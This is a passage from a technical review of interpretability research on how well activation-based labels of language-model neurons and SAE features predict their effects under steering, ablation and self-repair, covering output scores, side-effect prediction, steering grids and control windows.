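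Arad and colleagues don't report how many AxBench concepts remain after filtering, only that a threshold of 0.01 removes about 60% of the features in their sample from all layers. Their scores do set an upper limit on the share that remains, if each filtered average covers a subset of the same concepts. No concept can score below zero, so if a share $s$ remains with an average of 0.546, the average over all concepts is at least $0.546\,s$. That average is 0.293, so $s$ is at most 54%. At layer 31 the same calculation gives at most 82%. The real shares are probably a good deal lower, because the dropped concepts are unlikely to have all scored zero.

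The scores at layer 20 also don't rise steadily. They drop from 0.373 to 0.338 when the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.01, so the features removed in that step steered better on average than those that remained. Such jumps could occur if few concepts remained.

The filter also makes the comparison with other methods uneven, because it removes difficult concepts from the SAE's average but not from those of LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, and ReFT-r1. Arad and colleagues write that the filtered SAE reaches 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA (0.602), but ReFT-r1 scored higher (0.630), and the SAE reaches 87% of that. At layer 31, the filtered SAE beats ReFT-r1 (0.401) but not LoRA (0.580). Prompting scores far higher, more than 1.07 at both layers. Given these results, the published abstract of *SAEs Are Good for Steering*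 goes too far in putting SAEs level with existing supervised methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, continues the dispute by claiming that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

I think the output score is a sensible way to reject features that won't steer, but the AxBench test doesn't show that it helps someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept. AxBench pairs each concept with a single feature, so if that feature fails the filter, none is left for the concept. It would be better to take several candidate features for one concept and steer with the one that has the highest output score. Arad and colleagues describe roughly this procedure in their introduction, but AxBench's design didn't let them test it. They also tested no neurons and no SAEs on MLP layers, although a neuron's output weights would be enough to list candidate neurons for a concept.

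### Forecasting side effects

Computing one output score took Arad and colleagues about six seconds on one GPU, or about 27 hours for the 16,000 features of a single layer. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to use statistics alone to predict which features will steer cleanly.

By "cleanly", Duan means two things. The first is stability, or whether steering changes the logits in the same way in different texts. If $d_k$ is the list of logit changes in text $k$ of $n$, and $\bar d$ the average change, stability is

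$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |\cos(d_k, \bar d)|.$$

Stability is 1 if steering always pushes the logits along the same line. With two texts and changes of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the stability is 0.71. The second measure, collateral, is the number of commonly active SAE features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the logit change.

Duan measured both for 300 SAE features in each of four models, then fit a regression on how closely other decoder columns crowd around the feature's own, how often and with which other features it fires, and how strongly it affects the logits directly. In all four models, this regression ranked features better than a regression on firing frequency or on activation size. Its rank correlation with collateral was 0.56 in GPT-2 Small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.63 in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.38 in Gemma-2 2B. The best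 single predictor varied from model to model, so a rule of thumb learned on one model may not work on another.

For the practical test, Duan used the regression to pick 25 to 32 features it rated clean and the same number it rated messy, then steered them on new texts. The regression had not been trained on any of these features.

| Model | Stability: rated clean | Stability: rated messy | Collateral: rated clean | Collateral: rated messy |
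|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Stability differed significantly only in the two smallest models. Collateral differed significantly in every model except Pythia, but GPT-2's result is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests, and it weakens when steering is twice as strong. Duan added each decoder column only once, at the last token, so the results may not apply to the much stronger steering that changes whole texts.

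In the two larger models, even the features rated clean had low stability, meaning that their logit changes in different texts had little in common with their average. A single sentence about what steering such a feature does could describe only a small part of the effect. Duan also didn't test whether steering a clean feature moves the model's output toward the concept in its label.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that refusal-related features tend to need less steering strength when they are crowded, meaning that many similar decoder columns lie nearby. The rank correlations were as strong as −0.55 but weakened in deep layers. In GPT-2 Small, however, Duan found that crowded features disturbed more features downstream.

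### Choosing units by their effect

Another option is to skip labels and SAEs and search the model for whatever units produce the wanted behaviour. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, do this with what they call neurons. These are not MLP neurons but single entries in the output of an attention head, before the head's result goes into the residual stream. Their method, DSI, has three steps:

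1. Run the model on prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into French, and on prompts without examples. For each unit, record the average difference in activation between the two, $\delta$.
2. Multiply $\delta$ by the gradient of the right answer's logit with respect to the unit's activation. This estimates how much adding $\delta$ would raise that logit. Keep the $n$ units with the largest estimates.
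3. Change the set of units and the amount added to each, step by step, to make the right answer as probable as possible without ever using more than $n$ units.

The first step uses activations, and the second uses effects on the output, estimated with the same kind of adjusted gradient as RelP. The third step is needed because these estimates are unreliable. In Llama 3.2 3B, some of the units with the largest estimated effects lowered the logit of the correct French word, and the best amount to change one unit by depended on how the researchers had changed another.

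Ernst and colleagues tested 12 tasks on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question without examples, and accuracy was the share of answers whose first token was right. Intervening on 64 units gave an average accuracy of 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the model and type of task, compared with 0.01 to 0.28 without intervention. Skipping the third step lowered it to between 0.53 and 0.74. For many tasks, 4 to 32 units were enough. So a few units can switch on a behaviour, but they have to act together, and ranking units by their separate effects would often pick the wrong ones.

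Steering longer texts takes more units. On AxBench, Ernst and colleagues used at least 64 per concept. Performance held up with 1,024 units, about a third of the larger model's residual stream width, and fell with fewer. Among the 150 text concepts that DSI steered best in Gemma-2 9B, with 256 units per concept, they found 81 units that appeared in more than 80% of the sets. Those units can't represent any single concept, since they helped with topics as different as grammar and personal struggles. The rest of each set was more specific, since concepts with overlapping sets were mostly related in meaning.

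DSI needs more preparation than the output score. For AxBench, it required 72 example texts with each concept and 72 without, and then an optimisation for each concept. But it doesn't depend on an SAE having a suitable feature. DSI also doesn't describe the units it picks, so an engineer knows that a set of units produces the behaviour but not what each unit contributes.

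## Why do the two sides come apart?

Labels taken from activating text mostly failed to predict what happens when someone changes a neuron or SAE feature. One reason is that some labels are wrong about the text itself, as Huang and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL. There are at least five other reasons why even a label that is right about the text can be a poor predictor of the effect, and some have much better evidence than others.

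### Training fits the output to the next token

A neuron's activation depends on the text so far, while its output changes the prediction of what comes next. Training therefore fits the output weights to the words that follow the text that activates the neuron, and these words often differ from that text.

For a neuron in the last layer we can work this out exactly if we ignore normalisation. Training tries to lower $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $y$ that really came next. A training step on one text changes the output weights by

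$$\eta\,a\,\Big(e_y - \sum_w p_w\,e_w\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $a$ the activation and $e_w$ the unembedding vector of token $w$. The step moves the output weights toward the token that came next and away from the tokens that the model predicted. The input weights matter only through $a$, which determines how much each text counts.

Suppose the toy neuron, which fires on "trade", starts with output weights of zero. On the stream (2, 1, 0), the model gives "trade", "price" and "war" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the next word is "war", the training step changes the output weights by a multiple of (−0.67, −0.24, 0.91), which raises "war" and lowers the other two. Over many such texts, training makes the neuron promote "war" if that word follows more than 9% of the time. If "war" follows only 2% of the time, training makes the neuron suppress it, although the neuron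 still fires where "war" is a likely next word. That would explain the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, which fire mostly before years and make years less likely, but nobody has traced those neurons through training.

The two sides can differ because a neuron may detect one thing and promote another. This cause is well established, and it doesn't mean the label is wrong. Feature 5635, for example, responds to events and promotes the time words that often follow them. The two sides don't always differ, since about a third of the neurons in OLMo-7B write along a direction that they detect. In earlier layers, the output weights also adapt to whatever later layers can use, which need not correspond to any word.

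### Later layers change the effect from text to text

Later layers respond to the rest of the text as well as to a neuron's output, so the same output can have different effects in different contexts.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effect varies for SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. They used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. For each feature, they took up to 64 texts on which it was active and ran the rest of the model twice on each text, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without the feature. The difference between the two sets of logits is the feature's effect on that text. Their measure of consistency is the average cosine between the effects on different texts,

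$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the list of logit changes on text $i$ and $n$ the number of texts. If the effects on two texts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), $C$ is 0. Duan's stability score for the same pair is 0.71, because it compares each effect with their average.

Removing a feature subtracts its decoder column, multiplied by its activation, from the residual stream. This change has the same direction on every text, so any variation in the direction of $\Delta$ must come from the 13 layers after the SAE or from the final normalisation.

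The researchers studied two groups of features. The "value-like" features help the model recall which country a city is in. The "pointer-like" features are active whenever the model performs an operation on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in a random sequence, applying a rule about invented creatures, or translating a word. They counted a feature as having one consistent direction if $C$ was at least 0.80, and otherwise tested for looser patterns. The counts below are summed over the three SAEs and leave out value-like features with too few usable texts.

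| Pattern of effects | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Mostly within a few directions | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1%) |
| Opposite directions on one line, or several clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Spread over many directions | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No pattern fits | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

The pointer-like total counts some features more than once, because the same feature can serve several tasks.

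The inconsistent features can still be useful to the model. In one SAE, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task where the model has to look up which label goes with certain words. Removing nine other features with similar activations left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

The study is good evidence that a fixed list of promoted tokens would describe most of these features poorly. A feature that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another, so its effects should point in different directions even if it does the same job each time. But "promotes the word that followed this phrase earlier" would describe both effects correctly, so a feature with a low $C$ can still have an accurate output-side description.

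The 0.2% figure also depends on the strict cutoff, since a feature with a $C$ of 0.7 could still be fairly predictable. The researchers don't claim to know the shape of the effects in the largest category, where no pattern fits. The value-like group is broad. In one SAE, the selection procedure picked 12,900 features, a fifth of the total, and it's hard to believe that so many have much to do with countries. The results come from a single layer of a small model, but they agree with the low stability Duan found in Gemma-2 2B.

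### Much of the effect may lie outside the top activations

Explainers usually work from a neuron's top activating texts. If most of the neuron's effect occurs on other texts, a label that fits the top texts perfectly will still miss most of what the neuron does.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the absolute changes, starting with the image that activated the neuron most.

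| Images with the highest activation | Share of the neuron's total effect | Share in the last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

The top 100 images matter almost eight times as much as the average image, but they are so few that they account for only 1.5% of the total. An explainer that relies on them can also miss a neuron's other roles. For example, one neuron responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

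Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", chosen to predict its activation on all images, not only those that activate it most. When they replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones, their method scored more than three times as high as earlier methods at preserving the network's output. The description is still input-side, so it could be used to predict when a neuron activates but not how it affects the output.

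The shares in the table may understate the importance of strong activations. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its average activation, which the rest of the network may depend on for every image. Because the total uses absolute values, small changes with no pattern also add to it.

Language models may behave in the same way, but this is conjecture. It can't hold in the same form for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most text and so have no effect there to remove. It's more plausible for neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly zero. EleutherAI's finding that descriptions improve when the explainer sees examples from the whole activation range is some evidence for this, but that test measured activations, not effects.

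### A neuron can carry information that the model doesn't use

Suppose a second toy neuron has the same input weights as the first, (1, 0, 0), but output weights of zero. Its activation detects "trade" perfectly, but removing the neuron doesn't change the model's output.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, looked for information that two multilingual models, mainly M-BERT, encode but don't use. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of the vector the model keeps for each word, not MLP neurons. They ranked these entries by how informative they are about a grammatical attribute, such as whether a word is singular or plural. Two of their rankings came from probes, which are classifiers trained to predict the attribute from the vector. The third compared each entry's average value between groups of words that differ in the attribute,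 such as singular and plural words.

The researchers then changed the top-ranked entries and measured the effect on the model's predictions for that attribute. The entries ranked highest by averages weren't the best for training a classifier to predict the attribute, but the model used them more than it used the entries picked by the two probes. The researchers conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

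A probe can also be accurate without finding the attribute in the vectors. One of the two kinds of probe did well partly by memorising which words have which attribute. The researchers showed this by training it on random labels, which it also learned quite well.

The entries of a word's vector can therefore encode information that the model doesn't use, but it is less clear how often this happens with MLP neurons. Huang and colleagues found that swapping labelled neurons mostly had no more effect than swapping random ones, which is consistent with the encoded information going unused. But the entropy neurons showed that a neuron with large output weights probably does something, even if it isn't what the label suggests. AxBench found a similar case for directions in the residual stream, where a linear probe detected concepts well but steered the model badly.

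### Other components can compensate

Sometimes a description of what a neuron does is correct, but removing the neuron has little effect because other parts of the model make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on an unrelated prompt. In most layers, this lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it, because other layers compensated. Another attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token lowered it by less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

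Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect with single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change one would expect from the head's direct contribution alone. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They give two mechanisms:

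- Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter. The final normalisation then divides the stream by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Averaged over many heads, this made up for roughly 30% of the head's direct contribution, though they call that figure only a rough guide.
- Some MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. If the head adds 1 and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

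The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, claim that one mechanism does, at least for neurons and similar directions in one task. Four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had to say whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed the core's activation gradually. They used a scale, $\lambda$, on which 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer, and found that the contribution followed a straight line,

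$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $b$ and $\gamma$ are constants for each unit (in the paper, $b$ also differs between true and false statements).

Suppose a neuron has $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$. Normally it contributes −1, which works against the right answer. Moving the core to the halfway point changes the neuron's contribution to 0.5. The neuron follows the same linear rule in both cases, though it looks as if it had switched on to repair the damage. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 fit such a line with a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

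This account is simpler than one in which the model detects damage and repairs it, and it fits the cancelling neurons that Rushing and Nanda found, but it doesn't yet replace their conclusion. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one position in the text, and chose units whose most strongly promoted or suppressed tokens include words such as "true" or "lie". They say that the ratio of negative to positive slopes is specific to this selection. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in Ahmad and colleagues' audit, compared with 30% in Rushing and Nanda's work, but the two teams removed different kinds of unit and measured the share differently.

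The experiment also shows that the tokens a neuron promotes or suppresses don't determine its role. Neuron 8972 in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct suppresses "lie", "lies" and "lying", yet normally works slightly against the right verdict. When the researchers pushed the core far enough, the same neuron supported the verdict. An output-side description based on weights would be the same in both cases.

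Neurons that cancel the effects of other components are also hard to describe from the input side. McGrath and colleagues point out that these neurons respond to the model's internal computations, so they may have no clear meaning in terms of the input. An explainer would look for a common theme in the activating text, when the trigger is a prediction the model was about to make.

### What makes a description correct?

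Researchers disagree about what a description has to get right, and the causes above bear on each of the main positions.

On one view, a unit's meaning depends on both its causes and its effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature as a structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a vehicle, the internal signal, from its content, what the signal stands for. The content should explain how the signals interact to produce the model's behaviour, so it isn't enough for a signal to match something in the text. The best argument for this view is that some information in a model goes unused. If a unit is active on election news but the model never uses it, we can learn about the text from its activity, but not about how the model works.

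Many units have no single concept that fits both the input side and the output side. The toy neuron's activation predicts that "trade" is in the text, but the neuron makes "trade" less likely as the next word. It promotes "war", which need not be in the text. The review's definition covers the "presence or expression" of a concept and doesn't specify whether the effect has to be positive, so either word might qualify, which leaves open which one the label should name.

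A more practical view is that the input-side description is the right one for monitoring a model and the output-side description is the right one for steering it. It's therefore reasonable to write both and test them separately, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. On this view, the two descriptions don't need to agree, so it isn't surprising that the feature promotes "war" in texts about business competition.

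But many questions about a model involve both sides, as with the hypothetical feature that activates on dangerous requests and promotes refusal. The results from Hoang and colleagues make the two sides even harder to separate, because if a feature's effect depends on the text, an accurate output-side description has to mention the text. For a copying feature, one sentence has to cover both what the feature does and in which context.

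The third position is that a single neuron may be the wrong thing to describe. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use "feature" for single neurons, for directions and for parts of circuits, and that this reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Neurons often have several unrelated triggers, so there is reason to doubt that one label could be correct. In OpenAI's work on GPT-2 XL, combinations of neurons got much higher simulation scores than single neurons. The effect of removing one neuron also depends on how the others compensate, which is another argument for describing larger units.

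Using SAE features instead of neurons doesn't remove the gap between the two sides. SAE features are meant to have fewer unrelated triggers than neurons, but Hoang and colleagues found that their effects were inconsistent. Some single neurons also have large effects. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 18 accounts for 53% of the effect on true-or-false answers. It promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so even a short list of tokens gives a fair idea of what this neuron does.

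## What can go wrong when a description is tested by steering?

Much of the evidence about output-side descriptions comes from steering, and the result of a steering test depends on how the researchers steer. The toy neuron, which fires on "trade" and promotes "war", gives different results at different activations. On the stream (0, 1, 0), where the top word is "price", an activation of 0.5 adds 0.75 to "war" and leaves "price" on top, while an activation of 2 adds 3 and puts "war" on top. Someone who tried only the smaller activation might wrongly reject the description "promotes war".

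### How and where to push

Researchers can add a fixed amount to a unit's activation or clamp it at a fixed value. On text where the unit is inactive, the two have the same effect. Where the unit is already active, clamping its activation near the normal value changes little, while adding pushes the activation beyond that value.

Experimenters also have to choose which tokens to steer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamped at every token, Duan pushed once at the last token, and Paulo and colleagues pushed at the last token of the prompt and every token after it. Steering the earlier prompt tokens as well changes the vectors that attention copies from, so the model may respond to a distorted version of the prompt.

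The same steering amount also changes the residual stream proportionally more at some tokens than at others. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, had an average length of about 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the tokens the model wrote. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to the residual stream would make it 18% longer at the prompt average and 55% longer at the average for the model's tokens.

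Subtracting a large multiple of an SAE feature's decoder column can do more than remove the feature. The feature's activation never goes below zero, so the subtraction can push the residual stream somewhere the feature never takes it. To remove a feature, Paulo and colleagues run the stream through the SAE, record the reconstruction error, set the feature to zero, and add the error back to the new reconstruction. Without the last step, the test would also measure the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

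### A grid of steering tests

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the usual test, which steers one feature at one strength, covers only one cell of a larger grid. The rows are what one can push (a single feature, several features together, or a random direction), and the columns are the strengths, both positive and negative. They filled in parts of this grid for Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

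All three models answer open questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", from a narrow vocabulary, which makes features easy to find. Qwen's answers are about the philosophy of mind, Gemma's about not being human, and Llama's about science and what AI can do. The researchers looked for SAE features that were much more active on these answers than on recipes and car repairs.

Qwen's feature 26221 got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most strongly often began with the model denying that it has thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked Qwen eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each, while adding different amounts of the feature's decoder direction. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to the unsteered answers.

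| Amount added | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that a standard repetition check flags | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 |

Amplifying a disclaimer feature in Qwen unexpectedly made disclaimers disappear. At +500, the model often wrote in the voice of a philosopher "deep in contemplation and introspection". The researchers conclude that the label describes the feature only near its normal activation.

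I find this example less convincing than they do. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 used a reasonable variety of words and didn't repeat a five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The label may also have been wrong from the start. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 read the four texts that activated the feature most. Both described the feature as introspective reflection on personal thoughts, and neither mentioned disclaimers. That description would have predicted the contemplative voice quite well.

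Gemma's feature 3997, which also has a label about disclaimers, gives more readable results. Subtracting 200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, while word variety stayed at 0.98. The label predicted fewer disclaimers under suppression but not the change of voice, and most of the "we" answers still contained a disclaimer. It's unclear whether the change of voice comes from removing the feature or from pushing the stream past the point of removal, because the researchers did not base the amount subtracted on the feature's own activation.

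### Is the steered text still coherent?

The repetition check in the table flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row, or contains a long run of the same character. At +500, word variety had fallen by more than half, but the check flagged nothing because Qwen was repeating whole phrases rather than single words. Someone who relies on such a check can mistake broken text for a new behaviour.

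Another common check measures how unlikely the steered text is under the unsteered model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this check works backwards, because it passes repeated phrases, which are easy to predict, and fails a coherent change of voice, which is hard to predict.

They ran into this problem when they searched 50 Qwen features for further changes of voice, using 12,000 generated texts and a rule fixed in advance. The rule picked out one feature, whose steered texts were single words separated by commas, and missed feature 26221, their main example. They therefore can't use the search to estimate how often a label fails in this way. Word variety was better for spotting broken text, but they haven't compared it with human ratings.

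### Three features together

Testing one feature at a time can also miss what features do jointly. The researchers tested feature 26221 and two other Qwen features, one for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder at the cosmos. Qwen could still do ordinary tasks when they subtracted 500 of any one feature. When they subtracted 500 of all three, it wrote recipes with a normal layout but invented codes in place of content, such as a tomato soup at "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". The researchers infer that the three features can substitute for one another, and that the model needs at least one of them to write sensible content.

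But pushing three directions at once is also a bigger push, because the sum of these three is 1.91 times as long as one of them. A fair comparison therefore gives the single feature a similar total push. The table includes this comparison, with random directions as a further control.

| Model and direction of push | What went wrong | Three features | One feature, similar push | Random directions, similar push |
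|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, suppressing | invented codes, all prompts | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Gemma, amplifying | repetition, ordinary tasks | 58.3% | 38.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama, suppressing | repetition, ordinary tasks | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |

On Gemma, the single feature's push was 16% longer than that of the three together, and the difference in results (21 of 36 texts compared with 14) could be chance. On Llama, the researchers conclude that the size of the push explains the difference. The best evidence for a joint effect is from Qwen, where it rests on 7 of 72 texts.

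On Gemma and Llama, a random push did far less damage than a push of the same size along a feature, so the direction matters as well as the size. On Qwen, the comparison depends on the measure. The 50 random directions almost never produced invented codes, but they lowered word variety to 0.65, and the repetition check flagged 8.5% of their texts, compared with 4.2% for the three features. A baseline of random directions can therefore damage the text too.

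Steering with a random direction as a control tests whether the feature's direction matters more than an arbitrary one. Steering with another feature tests whether the effect is specific to the one under study. The researchers tried five other sets of three features that are active on ordinary tasks. None of the 360 resulting texts contained invented codes, but the share that failed the repetition check ranged from 8% to 54% across the sets. Shuffling descriptions among features, as Paulo and colleagues did, tests whether the description adds anything.

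### The control window of a single neuron

A fixed amount of steering can be too weak for one neuron and destroy the text for another. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, measures the dose for a single MLP neuron relative to the residual stream. If $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the stream, $\lVert w_{out} \rVert$ the length of the neuron's output weights and $t$ the amount added to its activation, then

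$$B = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert w_{out} \rVert}, \qquad g = \frac{t}{B}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

$B$ is the coherence budget, the dose at which the neuron adds a vector as long as the stream. The alignment, $\cos\theta$, measures how far the stream has turned toward the output weights, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. Later layers normalise the stream before they use it, so its direction matters more than its length. The formula assumes that the output weights are nearly at right angles to the stream before steering, as Liu found for all but a few neurons.

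For example, if the stream has length 80 and the output weights have length 2, the budget is 40. Adding 12 to the activation gives an alignment of 0.29, adding 40 gives 0.71, and adding 60 gives 0.83.

As the steering dose grows, the model's behaviour may change at some alignment, called the trigger. The text collapses into repetition at another alignment, called the ceiling. A neuron can control the behaviour coherently if its trigger lies below its ceiling, and the range between them is the control window. Liu admits that this condition is close to a definition, but the substantive claim is that one can predict the ceiling before steering.

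Two neurons show what a window looks like. On prompts of the form "a+b=", steering neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model give the product instead of the sum once the alignment reaches about 0.3. The model starts to break down at about 0.75. Steering neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switches English answers to Chinese, starting at an alignment of about 0.2. As a control, Liu steered ten random neurons in each of the two layers with similar budgets. Llama kept giving correct sums, and Qwen kept writing fluent English.

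The result also depends on how many tokens the model generates. The arithmetic neuron's product first appeared at the eighth token, so a test that stopped earlier would find no effect at any dose. In the middle of its window, the language neuron worked from the first token, but at an alignment of 0.20 it needed 96 tokens. After steering stopped, products remained in only 8% to 33% of cases, while Chinese continued in at least 83%, because a model tends to continue in the language of the text so far. A test that steers one token would probably detect the language neuron's effect and miss the arithmetic neuron's.

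To predict ceilings, Liu first steered random neurons in eight models. In seven, text collapsed at an average of 1.4 to 1.8 times the budget, but in Gemma-3-4B it collapsed at 0.31 times. On fifteen other neurons in five models, the predicted ceiling was off by 0.14 on average, or about 0.07 excluding the last fifth of the layers.

Because the alignment barely rises at high doses, an error of 0.14 leaves a wide range of possible doses. For a predicted ceiling of 0.83, which is a dose of 1.5 budgets, the text could collapse anywhere between about 1 and 4 budgets. Predictions of whether a neuron had a window were right for 11 of the 15, while always guessing "yes" would have been right for 10. The trigger still has to come from steering experiments or from similar behaviours, so the budget is useful for choosing a range of doses but can't replace the test.

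This work also gives one reason clamping and adding can disagree. Gemma 2 and 3 normalise the whole MLP output before adding it to the stream, which limits how far one neuron can push, however high its activation. Adding the output weights directly to the stream avoids this limit. In the Gemma tests, clamping never took the alignment above 0.19. Puri and colleagues found almost no steering effect when they multiplied the activations of neurons in Gemma-2-2B, and this limit may be part of the reason.

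### Who reads the steered text?

A program can check whether an answer is a product or a sum, but most descriptions can't be checked this way. Researchers instead ask a language model whether the steered text fits the description.

Puri and colleagues compared several possible judges with GPT-4o on about 288,000 ratings of whether a text expresses a concept. GPT-4o mini, the judge they used, agreed with GPT-4o in 93% of the cases where GPT-4o found no trace of the concept, 79% where it found the concept clearly expressed, and only 45% where it found a partial match. These figures measure agreement between two related models, not accuracy, and they are weak evidence about ratings of steered text, which is often repetitive or strange.

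AxBench guards against text that merely repeats the concept, but in the three-way test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, repetition would make the right set easier to find.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried a stricter procedure on the ten most changed groups of steered texts that had passed their repetition checks. For each group, one language model described the steered and unsteered texts without labels showing which was which. Two others then tried to refute the claim that the steered text was a coherent new voice. All twenty of these checks rejected the claim. The checkers had instructions to refute by default, so their verdicts alone are weak evidence. But the models that described the unlabeled texts also called eight of the ten steered groups looping or repetitive.

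### Activations that never occur in ordinary text

The main objection to steering tests is that they use activations the model never produces on its own. The philosophy feature in Qwen was on average about 12 units more active in philosophical answers than in ordinary tasks, but the researchers added 500 or 1,000. If the decoder column has a length of about 1, that is 40 to 80 times as much, although activations at single tokens can be far higher than the average. The neurons that change language or arithmetic when steered also normally turn the residual stream very little. Steering neuron 347 can make Qwen write Chinese, but this doesn't show that Qwen uses the neuron when it answers a Chinese question.

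The objection matters for a description of what a neuron does in ordinary text, but it doesn't matter much to someone who wants to steer a model, since the test matches the intended use. Researchers have three replies, though none resolves the objection alone.

Adjusting the steering strength so that every unit causes the same KL divergence, as Paulo and colleagues did, is fairer than steering all units by the same amount, but a unit with a weak effect may need a very large activation to reach that divergence. Researchers should also report how the activation compares with the unit's normal maximum.

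Keeping doses within the natural range addresses the objection more directly. Arora and colleagues came close by at most doubling the normal activation of neuron 8079, while Puri and colleagues steered an SAE feature at up to 50 times its highest natural activation. Even a normal activation can be unnatural in the wrong text, for instance when a neuron for recipes fires in a legal contract. Interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one text into another, also have this problem.

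Ablating a neuron on natural text removes only what it contributed there. This is the best evidence about the neuron's ordinary role, but it can understate that role if other parts of the model compensate. Setting the activation to zero can also be unnatural for a neuron whose activation is rarely zero, so replacing it with its average is often better. The same neuron can have a small effect when ablated and a large one when steered, and both results can be correct.

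### A fair test of one neuron

Take an invented neuron with output weights of length 2, in a stream of length 80. Its input-side description is "bad weather", and its output-side description is "promotes mentions of delays and cancellations". A fair test could go like this:

1. Fix both descriptions, and what counts as a match, before steering. Here a text matches the second one if it mentions something being late or called off.
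2. Measure the normal range. Over a million tokens, the activation averages 0.1, is around 4 on weather reports and never exceeds 8.
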